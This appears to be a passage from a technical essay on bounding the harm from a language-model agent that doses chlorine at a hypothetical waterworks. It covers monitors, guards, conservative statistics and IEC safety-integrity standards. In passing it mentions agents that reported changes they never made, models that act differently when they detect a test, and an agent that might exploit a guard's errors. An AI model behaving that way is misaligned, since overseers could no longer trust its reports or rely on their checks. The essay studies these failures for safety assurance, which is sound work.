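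Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. We therefore can't assume that the prompts are a good sample of real attacks, but the comparison doesn't prove that they are a poor one, since the queries came from ordinary use.

Estimation is also harder for an agent because it creates part of its own operational profile. Each dose changes the next chlorine reading, and each answer stays in the model's context, the text it uses to produce the next answer. Recordings from the years when people set the dose contain only situations that arose under their control, so the agent may soon reach one that no recording contains.

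The judge is a minor problem for *a*, where a program compares two numbers. For *u*, the judge might be a chemist or another language model. If it recognises only one harmful dose in five, a clean record of *n* commands limits the rate to 15/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Testing cannot limit the rate of any kind of harm that the judge never recognises. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless dose in 1,000 would also leave people 3,000 false alarms to review after three million tests. The judge must also check the plant's own log, since Joo and Kim's agents sometimes reported changes they had never made.

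An agent's past record may not predict its future behavior, because its environment can change, as a river does with the seasons and with what happens upstream. Bloomfield and Rushby also point to gradual changes inside the system, such as the accumulation of stored data. For example, an agent that has kept notes for six months works from text that a new copy has never read. The record is much less useful if the operator replaces the model, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

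### Steps that depend on one another

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, but an agent's successive commands are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs may drift into a region that the program handles badly and stay there for a while, or a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Both apply to the waterworks. A storm lasts for many commands, and a wrong conclusion about the analyser can stay in the model's context and influence every dose until someone clears it.

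Survey statisticians correct for clustering with a formula called the design effect. If the trials come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have correlation *ρ*, then *n* trials carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Suppose the agent starts each day with an empty context and issues 274 commands, so that each day's commands form one group. With a correlation of 0.1, the year's 100,000 commands carry about as much information as 3,500 independent ones. Kaur cautions that the formula is an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean record easier to obtain by luck.

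A safer method is to count whole days as trials, because days are closer to independent than commands. After a year with no harmful doses, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/365 on the proportion of days with a harmful dose. That is about three days a year, each with up to 274 harmful doses. Counting commands also gives a bound of about three failures a year, but these are single doses, and the bound holds only if commands are independent.

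Published tests do not always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of the report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts with a bad response. These figures give a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run of a model as an independent trial and extrapolates to sustained operation. Treating runs as independent is reasonable when the same prompt is run repeatedly from a fresh start, but even a thousand such runs are evidence about only that prompt.

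### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bloomfield and Rushby's even odds applied to a system about which nothing else was known. Engineers usually know something about their system, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with test results. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability before testing to every possible range of failure rates, and few assessors could defend one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an alternative, now called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a small part of the prior.

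Suppose an assessor at the works wants to claim that *u* is at most 10<sup>-6</sup>. The method has three steps.

1. The assessor states a partial belief, for instance 75 per cent confidence that *u* is at most 10<sup>-7</sup>. The assessor need not say how probability is spread within that range or above it.
2. Of all the distributions that fit this belief, the assessor takes the one that will make the claim look worst after a clean test. It puts the whole 75 per cent at exactly 10<sup>-7</sup>, because no other rate in the good range is so unlikely to give a clean record. It puts the other 25 per cent just above 10<sup>-6</sup>, because no other rate that breaks the claim is so likely to give one.
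3. The assessor updates this distribution by Bayes' rule. If *θ* is the initial confidence, *ε* the better rate and *L* the claimed limit, the confidence after *n* clean commands is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

With these figures, a million clean commands raise confidence from 75 to 88 per cent. The amount of testing the method saves depends almost entirely on the initial belief.

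| Initial confidence that *u* ≤ 10<sup>-7</sup> | Clean commands for 95% confidence that *u* ≤ 10<sup>-6</sup> | Years at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 33 |
| 75% | 2.1 million | 21 |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 8 |
| None stated (rule of three) | 3.0 million | 30 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its 95 per cent is how often the test would expose a worse system, whereas in the other rows it is the assessor's probability that the claim is true. Still, a weak initial belief clearly does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

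Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing cautious assumptions can require. They wanted about 99 per cent probability that a program would handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a complete prior in which every failure probability was equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure were enough. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, they needed between 39,000 and 47,000. A single failure raised that to between 52,000 and 63,000.

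Bloomfield and Rushby present the saving more favourably, noting that if assessors are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* clean hours likely. Nearly all of that assurance comes from the assessors' initial belief. The worst-case probability of getting through those 10*n* hours was already 95 per cent before testing, and the *n* clean hours raise it only to about 96.4 per cent.

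For conventional software, a close examination of the design can support that belief. Nobody understands a language model well enough for that, so even 75 per cent confidence that its *u* is below one in ten million seems hard to justify. The method seems better suited to the guard.

### When clean tests lower confidence

The calculation above still treated the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this exceeds the overall failure rate, failures cluster. The assessor states how strongly they suspect clustering and again assumes the worst about everything left unspecified.

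The table below continues the example, with 75 per cent initial confidence that *u* is at most 10<sup>-7</sup>. The last column replaces this with 75 per cent confidence that *u* is exactly zero.

| Clean commands | Confidence that *u* ≤ 10<sup>-6</sup>, tests certainly independent | With a 5% suspicion of clustering | Same suspicion, but *u* may be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
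| 1 million | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 3.5 million | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 30 million | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |

In the third column, confidence peaks at about 90 per cent and then falls, even though no harm has occurred. This is because the worst case that the suspicion allows is a system slightly worse than the claim whose outcomes are completely tied together. If its first command is harmless, so are all the rest, so its record is almost certain to stay clean however long the test. A good but imperfect system with a rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> should do harm about three times in 30 million commands, and has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record that long. As the clean record grows, it therefore increasingly favours the worst case over the good system.

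Salako and Zhao describe ordinary faults in testing that would look the same as complete dependence. The test cases may all have been easy, or the judge may have missed the failures. An engineer who saw 30 million flawless results from a language model would probably suspect the test as well. Even a small suspicion can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of their examples with 100,000 clean tests, a 0.35 per cent suspicion of clustering raised the 99 per cent bound from 4.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 0.1.

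If the system might have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling, as in the last column, because a faultless system produces clean results forever. Nobody can credibly claim that a language model with random sampling might have no faults.

A few failures during the test can also prevent the fall. If some commands fail and others succeed, the outcomes cannot be completely dependent, and later successes again count in the system's favour. This requires much more testing and does not work if the assessor's initial suspicion of clustering was too strong. The result is mainly a problem for *u*, because the model's 100 violations a year already rule out complete dependence in the estimate of *a*.

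### ProbGuard's learned model of the agent

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls ordinary safety tests "spot checks" because they cover only special cases but are used to judge an AI in general. Another approach is to estimate the risk while the agent is operating, for the situation it is in.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, a later version of the Pro2Guard mentioned above. Experts choose a handful of yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard records the agent at work and counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times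 and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that step is about 17 per cent.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A standard program can use the chain to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this chance falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions so that it can replan. At the waterworks, such a monitor might detect, before any single dose breaks a rule, that cloudy water and two low doses in a row often precede too little chlorine.

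The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

| Setting | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe falls below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it falls below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and replan if it falls below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting avoided most harm largely by stopping most of the work. Warning the agent seems a better tradeoff, although it still left one outcome in seven unsafe, far more than a waterworks could accept.

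The researchers also tried ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, which did not use a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it raised no false alarms on safe journeys and gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead. In three scenarios, however, the warnings came less than a second ahead, and in one only a hundredth of a second. With a threshold of 70 per cent, it gave warnings up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised an alarm on every safe journey.

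ProbGuard includes a theorem that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe will be within a chosen error of the true one, with a chosen confidence. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the researchers calculate that the household agents need between 530 and 100,000 runs per model. The car needs 185 to 1,016 runs, under a weaker form of the guarantee. The researchers used 30 runs in each case and state that they were testing usefulness, not certifying anything.

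With an error of 0.1, a true risk of one in ten could appear as zero, and reducing the error to one in a million would take millions of runs even in the most favourable case. Even that many runs would not be enough, because the theorem assumes that the chosen states capture everything relevant about the agent's past. A language model's next action may depend on a remark 40 messages back that the yes-or-no facts leave out, and the guarantee does not cover the resulting error. The chain also comes from recordings made before deployment, so it does not describe how the agent behaves after a warning.

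*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) addresses one of these weaknesses by updating a similar model while the agent works. It is a proof of concept for an agent that repairs programs. Developers define the states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measured effect on safety.

### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that several theories of the world may fit the data equally well but give different estimates of how dangerous an action is. If one of the theories is right but we don't know which, the highest estimate is always a safe upper bound on the probability of harm, whereas a majority vote could miss the danger. The paper excludes theories that the data have made implausible, to keep one wild theory from blocking every action.

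In their main theorem, a computer ranks the theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far. It keeps each theory that holds at least a share *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let *π* be the probability that the true theory had before any data. If *α* is smaller than *δπ*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every moment and for every action,

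true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof relies on the fact that real-world data rarely make the true theory look improbable. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. Unless that happens, the true theory stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true one. The data points need not be independent, which suits an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. A simpler version for independent data uses just one cautious theory, but it holds only after some unknown amount of data.

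Suppose three theories remain at the waterworks for a proposed dose. The first has a probability of 90 per cent and implies a 10<sup>-7</sup> chance of harm, the second has 9.9 per cent and implies 10<sup>-4</sup>, and the third has 0.1 per cent and implies one half. If *α* is 0.01, the computer drops the third theory and the bound is 10<sup>-4</sup>. If *α* is 0.0005, it keeps all three, the bound is one half, and the guard refuses the dose. If the true theory started with a probability of 1 per cent, a 95 per cent guarantee requires *α* below 0.0005.

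Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the game. The rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 possible theories, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. Over 10,000 games, the guard rejected almost every action when *α* was very small and allowed frequent explosions when it was large. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that averaged over all the theories. With 1,024 equally likely starting theories, a 95 per cent guarantee needs *α* below roughly 0.00005, which is at the cautious end.

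The theorem is much harder to apply to real agents because it requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, and no one can list the possible theories of a river, a treatment plant and a language model. Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities either, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include the effect of the network's errors and the possibility that the agent learns to exploit them. They also leave to future work how to collect data about harm. If a faulty analyser records unsafe water as safe, the data will favour a theory that predicts the analyser's readings over one that predicts what happens to the people who drink the water.

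Even if those problems were solved, the waterworks would need a far stricter guarantee. With *δ* at 5 per cent, the bound may have a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, and the theorem does not limit the harm if it is. To meet a target of 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year, *δ* would have to be tiny. The guard would then have to account for theories with almost no support in the data, and it would probably reject nearly every dose.

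## Dividing a risk target among components with safety integrity levels

Plant engineers usually divide a risk target among several components, which is called apportionment, and work out how reliable each one has to be. Their usual method comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. IEC 61511 adapts the method for process plants such as refineries and would be the natural choice for a waterworks. Its main part dates from 2016, and IEC (2026) still sells that version, with a 2017 amendment.

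### From a tolerable risk to an integrity level

Engineers first estimate how often a hazardous event would happen without protection and how much harm it would do. They then decide how often they can tolerate an event that severe. Dividing the unprotected frequency by the tolerable frequency gives the risk reduction they need, which they assign to one or more safety functions. A safety function detects a particular danger and acts to keep the plant safe, as the guard does when it blocks an overdose.

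Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), on one of two scales.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly figure per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10 to 100 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.009 to 0.09 |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 100 to 1,000 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.0009 to 0.009 |
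| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.00009 to 0.0009 |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0.000009 to 0.00009 |

The choice of scale depends on how often the function has to act. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand when demands come at most once a year, which is called low demand mode. They use the hourly failure rate when demands come more often, which is called high demand mode, and for functions that keep a plant safe continuously.

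The two scales match at about one demand a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 10,000 fails 0.0001 times a year, or about 10<sup>-8</sup> times an hour.

The standard does not prescribe a level for any particular function, but it does limit what engineers may claim. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets the lowest permitted failure target for a single safety system at 10<sup>-5</sup> per demand or 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, even if parts inside that system are duplicated. According to a note, these limits reflect what fairly complex systems can achieve at present, and simple systems may do better. A chlorine guard that compares one number with two limits is arguably simple, although the computer it runs on may not be.

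For the waterworks, the two scales give different answers. The guard faces 100 demands a year and the target is 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year, so the guard must reduce the risk by a factor of 100 / 10<sup>-4</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup>. That is ten times the largest reduction a SIL 4 function provides. On the hourly scale, the same target is about 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> failures per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. The standard's rule selects the hourly scale because the guard faces far more than one demand a year. An operator following the rule could therefore conclude that a SIL 3 guard is enough, even though no SIL is high enough by the first calculation.

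### Breakdowns and design faults

The hourly scale suits equipment that works until it breaks. Suppose the guard has a perfect design but runs on hardware that eventually wears out. The guard blocks every bad dose while the hardware works and none after it breaks down. At the model's present error rate, the first harmful dose would follow the breakdown by about four days on average. If the model made twice as many errors, that dose would come sooner, but the hardware would not break down more often. The number of harmful incidents therefore roughly equals the number of breakdowns.

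When demands are rare, an inspector will usually find a breakdown before the next demand. Suppose the guard breaks down *λ* times a year and an inspector tests it every *T* years. Each breakdown lasts *T*/2 years on average, so the guard is out of order for a fraction *λT*/2 of the time, which is its probability of failure on demand. With *D* demands a year, harm occurs *DλT*/2 times a year. When *D* exceeds 2/*T*, this formula gives more incidents than breakdowns, and *λ* is the better estimate if the first incident reveals the fault. With yearly tests, the threshold is two demands a year, close to the standard's boundary of one.

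A design fault behaves differently because it is there from the first day and every demand is a new chance to trigger it. If the guard misreads one bad dose in 10,000, it will let through 0.01 bad doses a year, and twice as many if the model makes twice as many errors.

Stating the limit per hour does not relax it. The guard faces about 0.011 demands an hour, so one miss in a million demands equals 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> failures per hour. However, the meaning of the SIL label changes with the scale. SIL 3 stands for one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands in low demand mode, but on the hourly scale at the waterworks it would have to stand for one in 114,000 to 1.14 million.

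Even for breakdowns, the hourly figure is a rate of incidents, whereas the waterworks target is a rate of harmful doses. If nobody noticed a broken guard until the yearly inspection, it would let through about 50 bad doses on average. With 10<sup>-4</sup> breakdowns a year, the expected number of harmful doses would be 0.005 a year, or 50 times the target. The works could avoid this by sending the guard a bad command every day as a test. A breakdown would then last half a day on average and let through about 0.14 bad doses. The daily test would reveal a design fault only if the guard mishandled that particular command.

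### Dividing the reduction among layers

No single system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of a million, so the plant would need several protective layers. A common way to account for them is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). For each scenario, a team estimates how often it begins, multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with the tolerable frequency.

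IEC 61511 limits how much of this protection can come from the plant's ordinary control system, as the safety consultancy Kenexis explains in its podcast. When engineers use that system as a protective layer, they may claim that it reduces risk by a factor of at most 10. They may count at most two items from the system in one scenario, and if a fault in the system starts the scenario, that fault is one of the two.

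Suppose half of the model's 100 bad doses a year are overdoses, and the works assigns half of the total target, or 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> a year, to overdoses. The analysis might look like this.

| Layer | Chance that it fails | Overdoses still getting through each year |
|---|---|---|
| None: the model's own output | | 50 |
| Range check in the ordinary control software | 0.1 | 5 |
| Separate guard | 0.001 | 0.005 |
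| Chlorine analyser that shuts off the dosing pump | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

The agent and the range check are the two items allowed from the control system. The separate guard faces five overdoses a year, so it is in high demand mode. Its failure rate of 0.005 a year puts it in the SIL 2 band. The analyser has to act only about once in 200 years, so it is in low demand mode. Its failure rate of one in 100 is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

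None of these layers needs to be exceptionally reliable, but multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. They would not if someone had copied the same wrong limit into all of them. The budget also leaves no room for permitted doses that do harm or for commands that bypass the guard. A real works would have to reserve part of the target for both, so the layers would have to be more reliable than the table suggests.

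Engineers can also change the plant so that it needs less protection. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, describes the order of preference in IEC 61508 as inherently safe design first, then guards, then information for users. A smaller pump or a weaker chlorine solution could make a dangerous overdose physically impossible, whatever the model proposes. But the works might then be unable to deliver the large dose it needs after a storm.

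### What a level means for software

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear, from systematic failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the design or the instructions, and recurs until someone corrects that cause. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

Engineers can calculate a rate of random failures by testing thousands of identical relays. They usually have no comparable data for a new program, so the standard covers how the program is developed instead. According to the British standards body BSI's notice of the draft, the software part sets out development techniques and grades them by the required "systematic capability", a rating from 1 to 4 for how well a component's development protects it against systematic faults. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so "SIL 3 software" means software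 developed well enough for use in a SIL 3 function.

The recommended tests become more thorough as the SIL rises. At SIL 2, the current edition highly recommends tests that run every statement in the program at least once. SIL 3 adds tests that take every branch, and SIL 4 adds tests that show each condition affecting a decision on its own. These tests would be quick for a chlorine guard because the program has few branches. They could miss an error in the data, such as a limit of 40 instead of 4.0, if the test's author copied the limit from the same wrong document. IEC's draft of the software part has separate guidance on systems that users configure with data, which would include a guard with adjustable limits.

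Engineers disagree about whether a level achieved through such methods implies a probability. The 2025 draft says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets engineers claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they have fulfilled all the standard's requirements. The requirements come from industrial experience and judgement, so a team that follows the SIL 3 methods may use a SIL 3 probability in its calculations without having measured one.

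Engineers have a practical reason to assign software a failure rate. A safety function may include a sensor, a program and a valve, and engineers have failure rates for the sensor and the valve. If they leave the program out of the sum, they treat its probability of failure as zero, which is surely too low. Aviation regulators, by contrast, assign software no failure rate, as the JAA guidance shows.

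The waterworks example is a reason not to infer a probability of failure from the level. The guard's code and the methods used to write it would be the same whether it faced one demand a year or 100. Yet a SIL 3 label would imply a probability of failure on demand about 100 times lower at 100 demands a year. The development methods alone cannot justify both figures. Frequent demands do expose common faults sooner, so operators can correct them. But a fault that affects one demand in 100,000 would appear at the works only about once in a thousand years, which is still ten times the target.

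It seems more reasonable to use the level to decide how much care a program needs. The level is some evidence that the program is good, but it does not establish that a guard misses at most one demand in a million.

### Strict monitors and less strict main channels

Aviation guidelines also let engineers put most of their effort into a protective component. DO-178C grades aircraft software from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. If a monitor checks a function for dangerous behaviour, developers can assign the strict level to the monitor and give the function only the level that its complete loss would warrant. The monitor must be able to detect the relevant failures, and no single failure may disable both the function and the monitor.

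At the waterworks, the guard would get the strict level and the model a lower one. But losing the dosing function is dangerous, so the model's level could not be much lower unless a conventional controller could take over and set a suitable dose. With that backup, losing the model would be mostly an inconvenience.

The aircraft systems guideline ARP4754A also limits this relief. When a catastrophe would require independent components to fail together, one component at level A can allow the others to drop to level C, but no lower. Level C still requires developers to test software against detailed requirements, with tests that run every statement. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so running every line of the program that executes it would reveal very little about how the model behaves.

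*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, whose integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. An AI component that is hard to verify performs an ASIL D function, such as perception for self-driving. A simpler monitor, which engineers can verify to a lower level such as ASIL B, detects the AI component's failures and brings the car to a safe state. The paper presents this as a clear and defensible path to certification.

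That conclusion seems too optimistic, because the monitor gets a weaker level here than the strict one it gets in aviation. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent components at ASIL B, but the AI component would then have to meet ASIL B itself, which is the difficulty the monitor was supposed to solve. The proposal also depends on a safe state, which the waterworks lacks.

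### How much credit a language model can receive

IEC 61511 sets a second limit on ordinary control systems, for cases where their failure causes the danger. Engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. Kenexis describes this as probably the most disputed sentence in the standard. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect treating the control loop as a SIL 1 safety function and must develop it as one.

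The standard does not mention language models, but an agent that sets the dose does the work of an ordinary control system. The works has counted 100 bad doses a year, about a thousand times the limit, so it can use that figure unchanged. The limit does affect harmful doses within the guard's permitted range. The invented figure of 0.1 such doses a year is about 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, already close to the limit. However good its next model is, the works could claim no fewer than about 0.09 a year, nearly 900 times the target. Any further reduction would have to come from another layer, such as the analyser.

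The assumed quality of the model largely determines how good the guard has to be.

| Assumption about the model | Bad doses reaching the guard each year | Reduction the guard must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Every command may be bad | 100,000 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| The measured record of one error in 1,000 holds | 100 | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| The model is as good as IEC 61511 lets an ordinary control system be | 0.09 | about 900 |

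A conventional dosing controller that reached the limit in the last row would need only a SIL 2 guard. The requirement of one miss in a million arises mostly because the model makes so many errors.

TR 5469 gives a more direct answer, because it concerns AI in safety systems. It classifies each use of AI by its role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Waterworks example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A language model decides whether each dose is safe |
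| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for signs of faults in the guard |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety system, with or without automated decisions in the function it helps develop | A model helps to write the guard's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The agent proposes doses |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model writes monthly reports on a separate computer |

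The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, as the dosing agent does. The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Engineers know of no adequate methods for class III technology. According to the report, deep learning models are expected to fall into class II or III. A large language model most plausibly belongs in class III.

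For class III at any usage level from A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards whatever the class. The works would therefore do best to argue for level D by showing that the model cannot interfere with the guard and that the guard handles anything the model sends. This argument gives the model no credit for reducing risk, as in the first row of the table above.

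Relying on the model's record makes it harder to place the agent in Level C, which covers AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the works needs the model's record of one error in 1,000 to meet its target, a rise in that error rate is critical. The agent then looks more like part of the safety function, even though nobody designed it to be.

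Separating the model from the guard is easier. The draft software part of IEC 61508 has an annex on preventing programs on the same computer from interfering with one another. The guard needs memory that the agent cannot alter and enough processor time even if the agent sends a flood of commands. Running the guard on a separate computer is simpler still.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) questions whether TR 5469 fits AI that controls equipment. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin contrasts this with a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. The network's output was a command to equipment, a difference Ladkin considers irreconcilable.

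The objection is weaker for the waterworks agent, which Ladkin's paper does not consider. The agent fits the report's description quite well, because a language model produces text and conventional software turns it into a pump command. But the description also suggests that engineers can treat the conventional part with existing methods, and here that part does little more than pass on the model's choice. Ladkin also points out that IEC 61508's techniques cannot deal with "black box" software whose internal workings resist analysis, and that engineers dispute the use of statistics to evaluate safety-related software.

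### A language model as the safety function

Using a second language model as the guard would be usage level A1. Taukoor and colleagues tested four small models on 50 pairs of a command and a machine state, 33 of them unsafe. They gave each model the rules and the machine's state, and took the most frequent of five answers.

Their figures imply that Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B each allowed one of the 33 unsafe commands, a miss rate of 3 per cent, which would put both in the SIL 1 band. But Llama refused 15 of the 17 safe commands, whereas Mistral refused one. Integrity levels are based only on dangerous failures, so a useful guard and one that stops nearly everything could receive the same level.

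The sample is also too small to support SIL 1. With one miss in 33, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 14 per cent, and SIL 1 requires less than 10 per cent. Today's leading models would probably do much better than these small ones. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 50 right, as expected, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Engineers who can write the rule down have little reason to let a language model apply it.

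### Where the new standards stand

TR 5469 contains only guidance, so nobody can comply with it or violate it, although Ladkin expects courts to treat it as a sign of good practice. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI explains that existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, the first part will cover the use of conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI. The waterworks guard is such a function. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its voting period closed on 11 April 2026.

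The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on its general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition was still listed as in development in mid-November (IEC, 2026). The vote on the software part closed the same day. That part adds requirements for regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. These requirements matter for a guard whose limits change with the seasons.

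In the 2025 draft, the general requirements apply to class I AI and, together with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to class II AI. The general requirements do not list class III algorithms as covered, although engineers may assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs them. BSI's notice of the software part also names class III, but the wording is garbled and does not explain how such software could comply. Even if a language model qualified as class II, the works would need TS 22440, which was still unfinished in the spring.

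The IET, a British engineering institution, acknowledges in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that there is a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend. It expects engineers to fill the gap with other kinds of safety argument. For the waterworks, the most promising argument concerns the guard, because a program that compares a dose with two limits may be simple enough for engineers to show that it probably has no faults.

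## Bounding the risk with a guard that may be free of faults

In the early 1990s, British engineers had to assess a simple protective system of this kind at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware. Nobody thought a program of that size could be free of faults, so engineers claimed only that it would fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

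*The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a safety requirement that allowed the pair only one failure in ten million demands. The assessors seem to have reached that figure by crediting the secondary system with one failure in 10,000 demands and multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities. They knew that the systems might not fail independently, but they thought one in 10,000 was so pessimistic for such simple equipment that it made up for any dependence. Littlewood points out that nobody had estimated how strongly the failures were linked, so nobody could tell how much pessimism was enough.

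The link between the two systems' failures can be strong. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if the two fail independently on the hard demands, they fail together on one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate of one in a million found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

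Littlewood avoided this problem by asking how likely the simple system is to contain any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. An engineer may reasonably believe that a very simple design never fails, since simplicity and proof can support that belief, and still reject a claim that it fails once in a billion hours. Anyone making that claim accepts that the design has faults, and would need an impossible amount of testing to show that they cause failures so rarely.

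### The theorem step by step

Littlewood and Rushby turned this idea into a theorem about two channels, meaning two components that do the same protective job. Channel A is complex and fails on a randomly selected demand with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>. Channel B is simple and has a probability of imperfection *p*<sub>B</sub>. A perfect channel never fails because of its design, however long it runs. (Hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation.) Since either channel can make the plant safe, the pair fails only if both do. The theorem states that

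probability that the pair fails on a demand ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

A finished program either has a fault or has none, so it may seem odd to give it a probability of being imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain a closely related version of this probability with two urns. The first urn holds every demand the plant could face, with a black ball for each demand that A mishandles. The second holds every program that comparable teams might have written for B using the same methods, with a black ball for each faulty program. Building B is like drawing one ball from the second urn, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that the ball is black.

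The proof has three steps.

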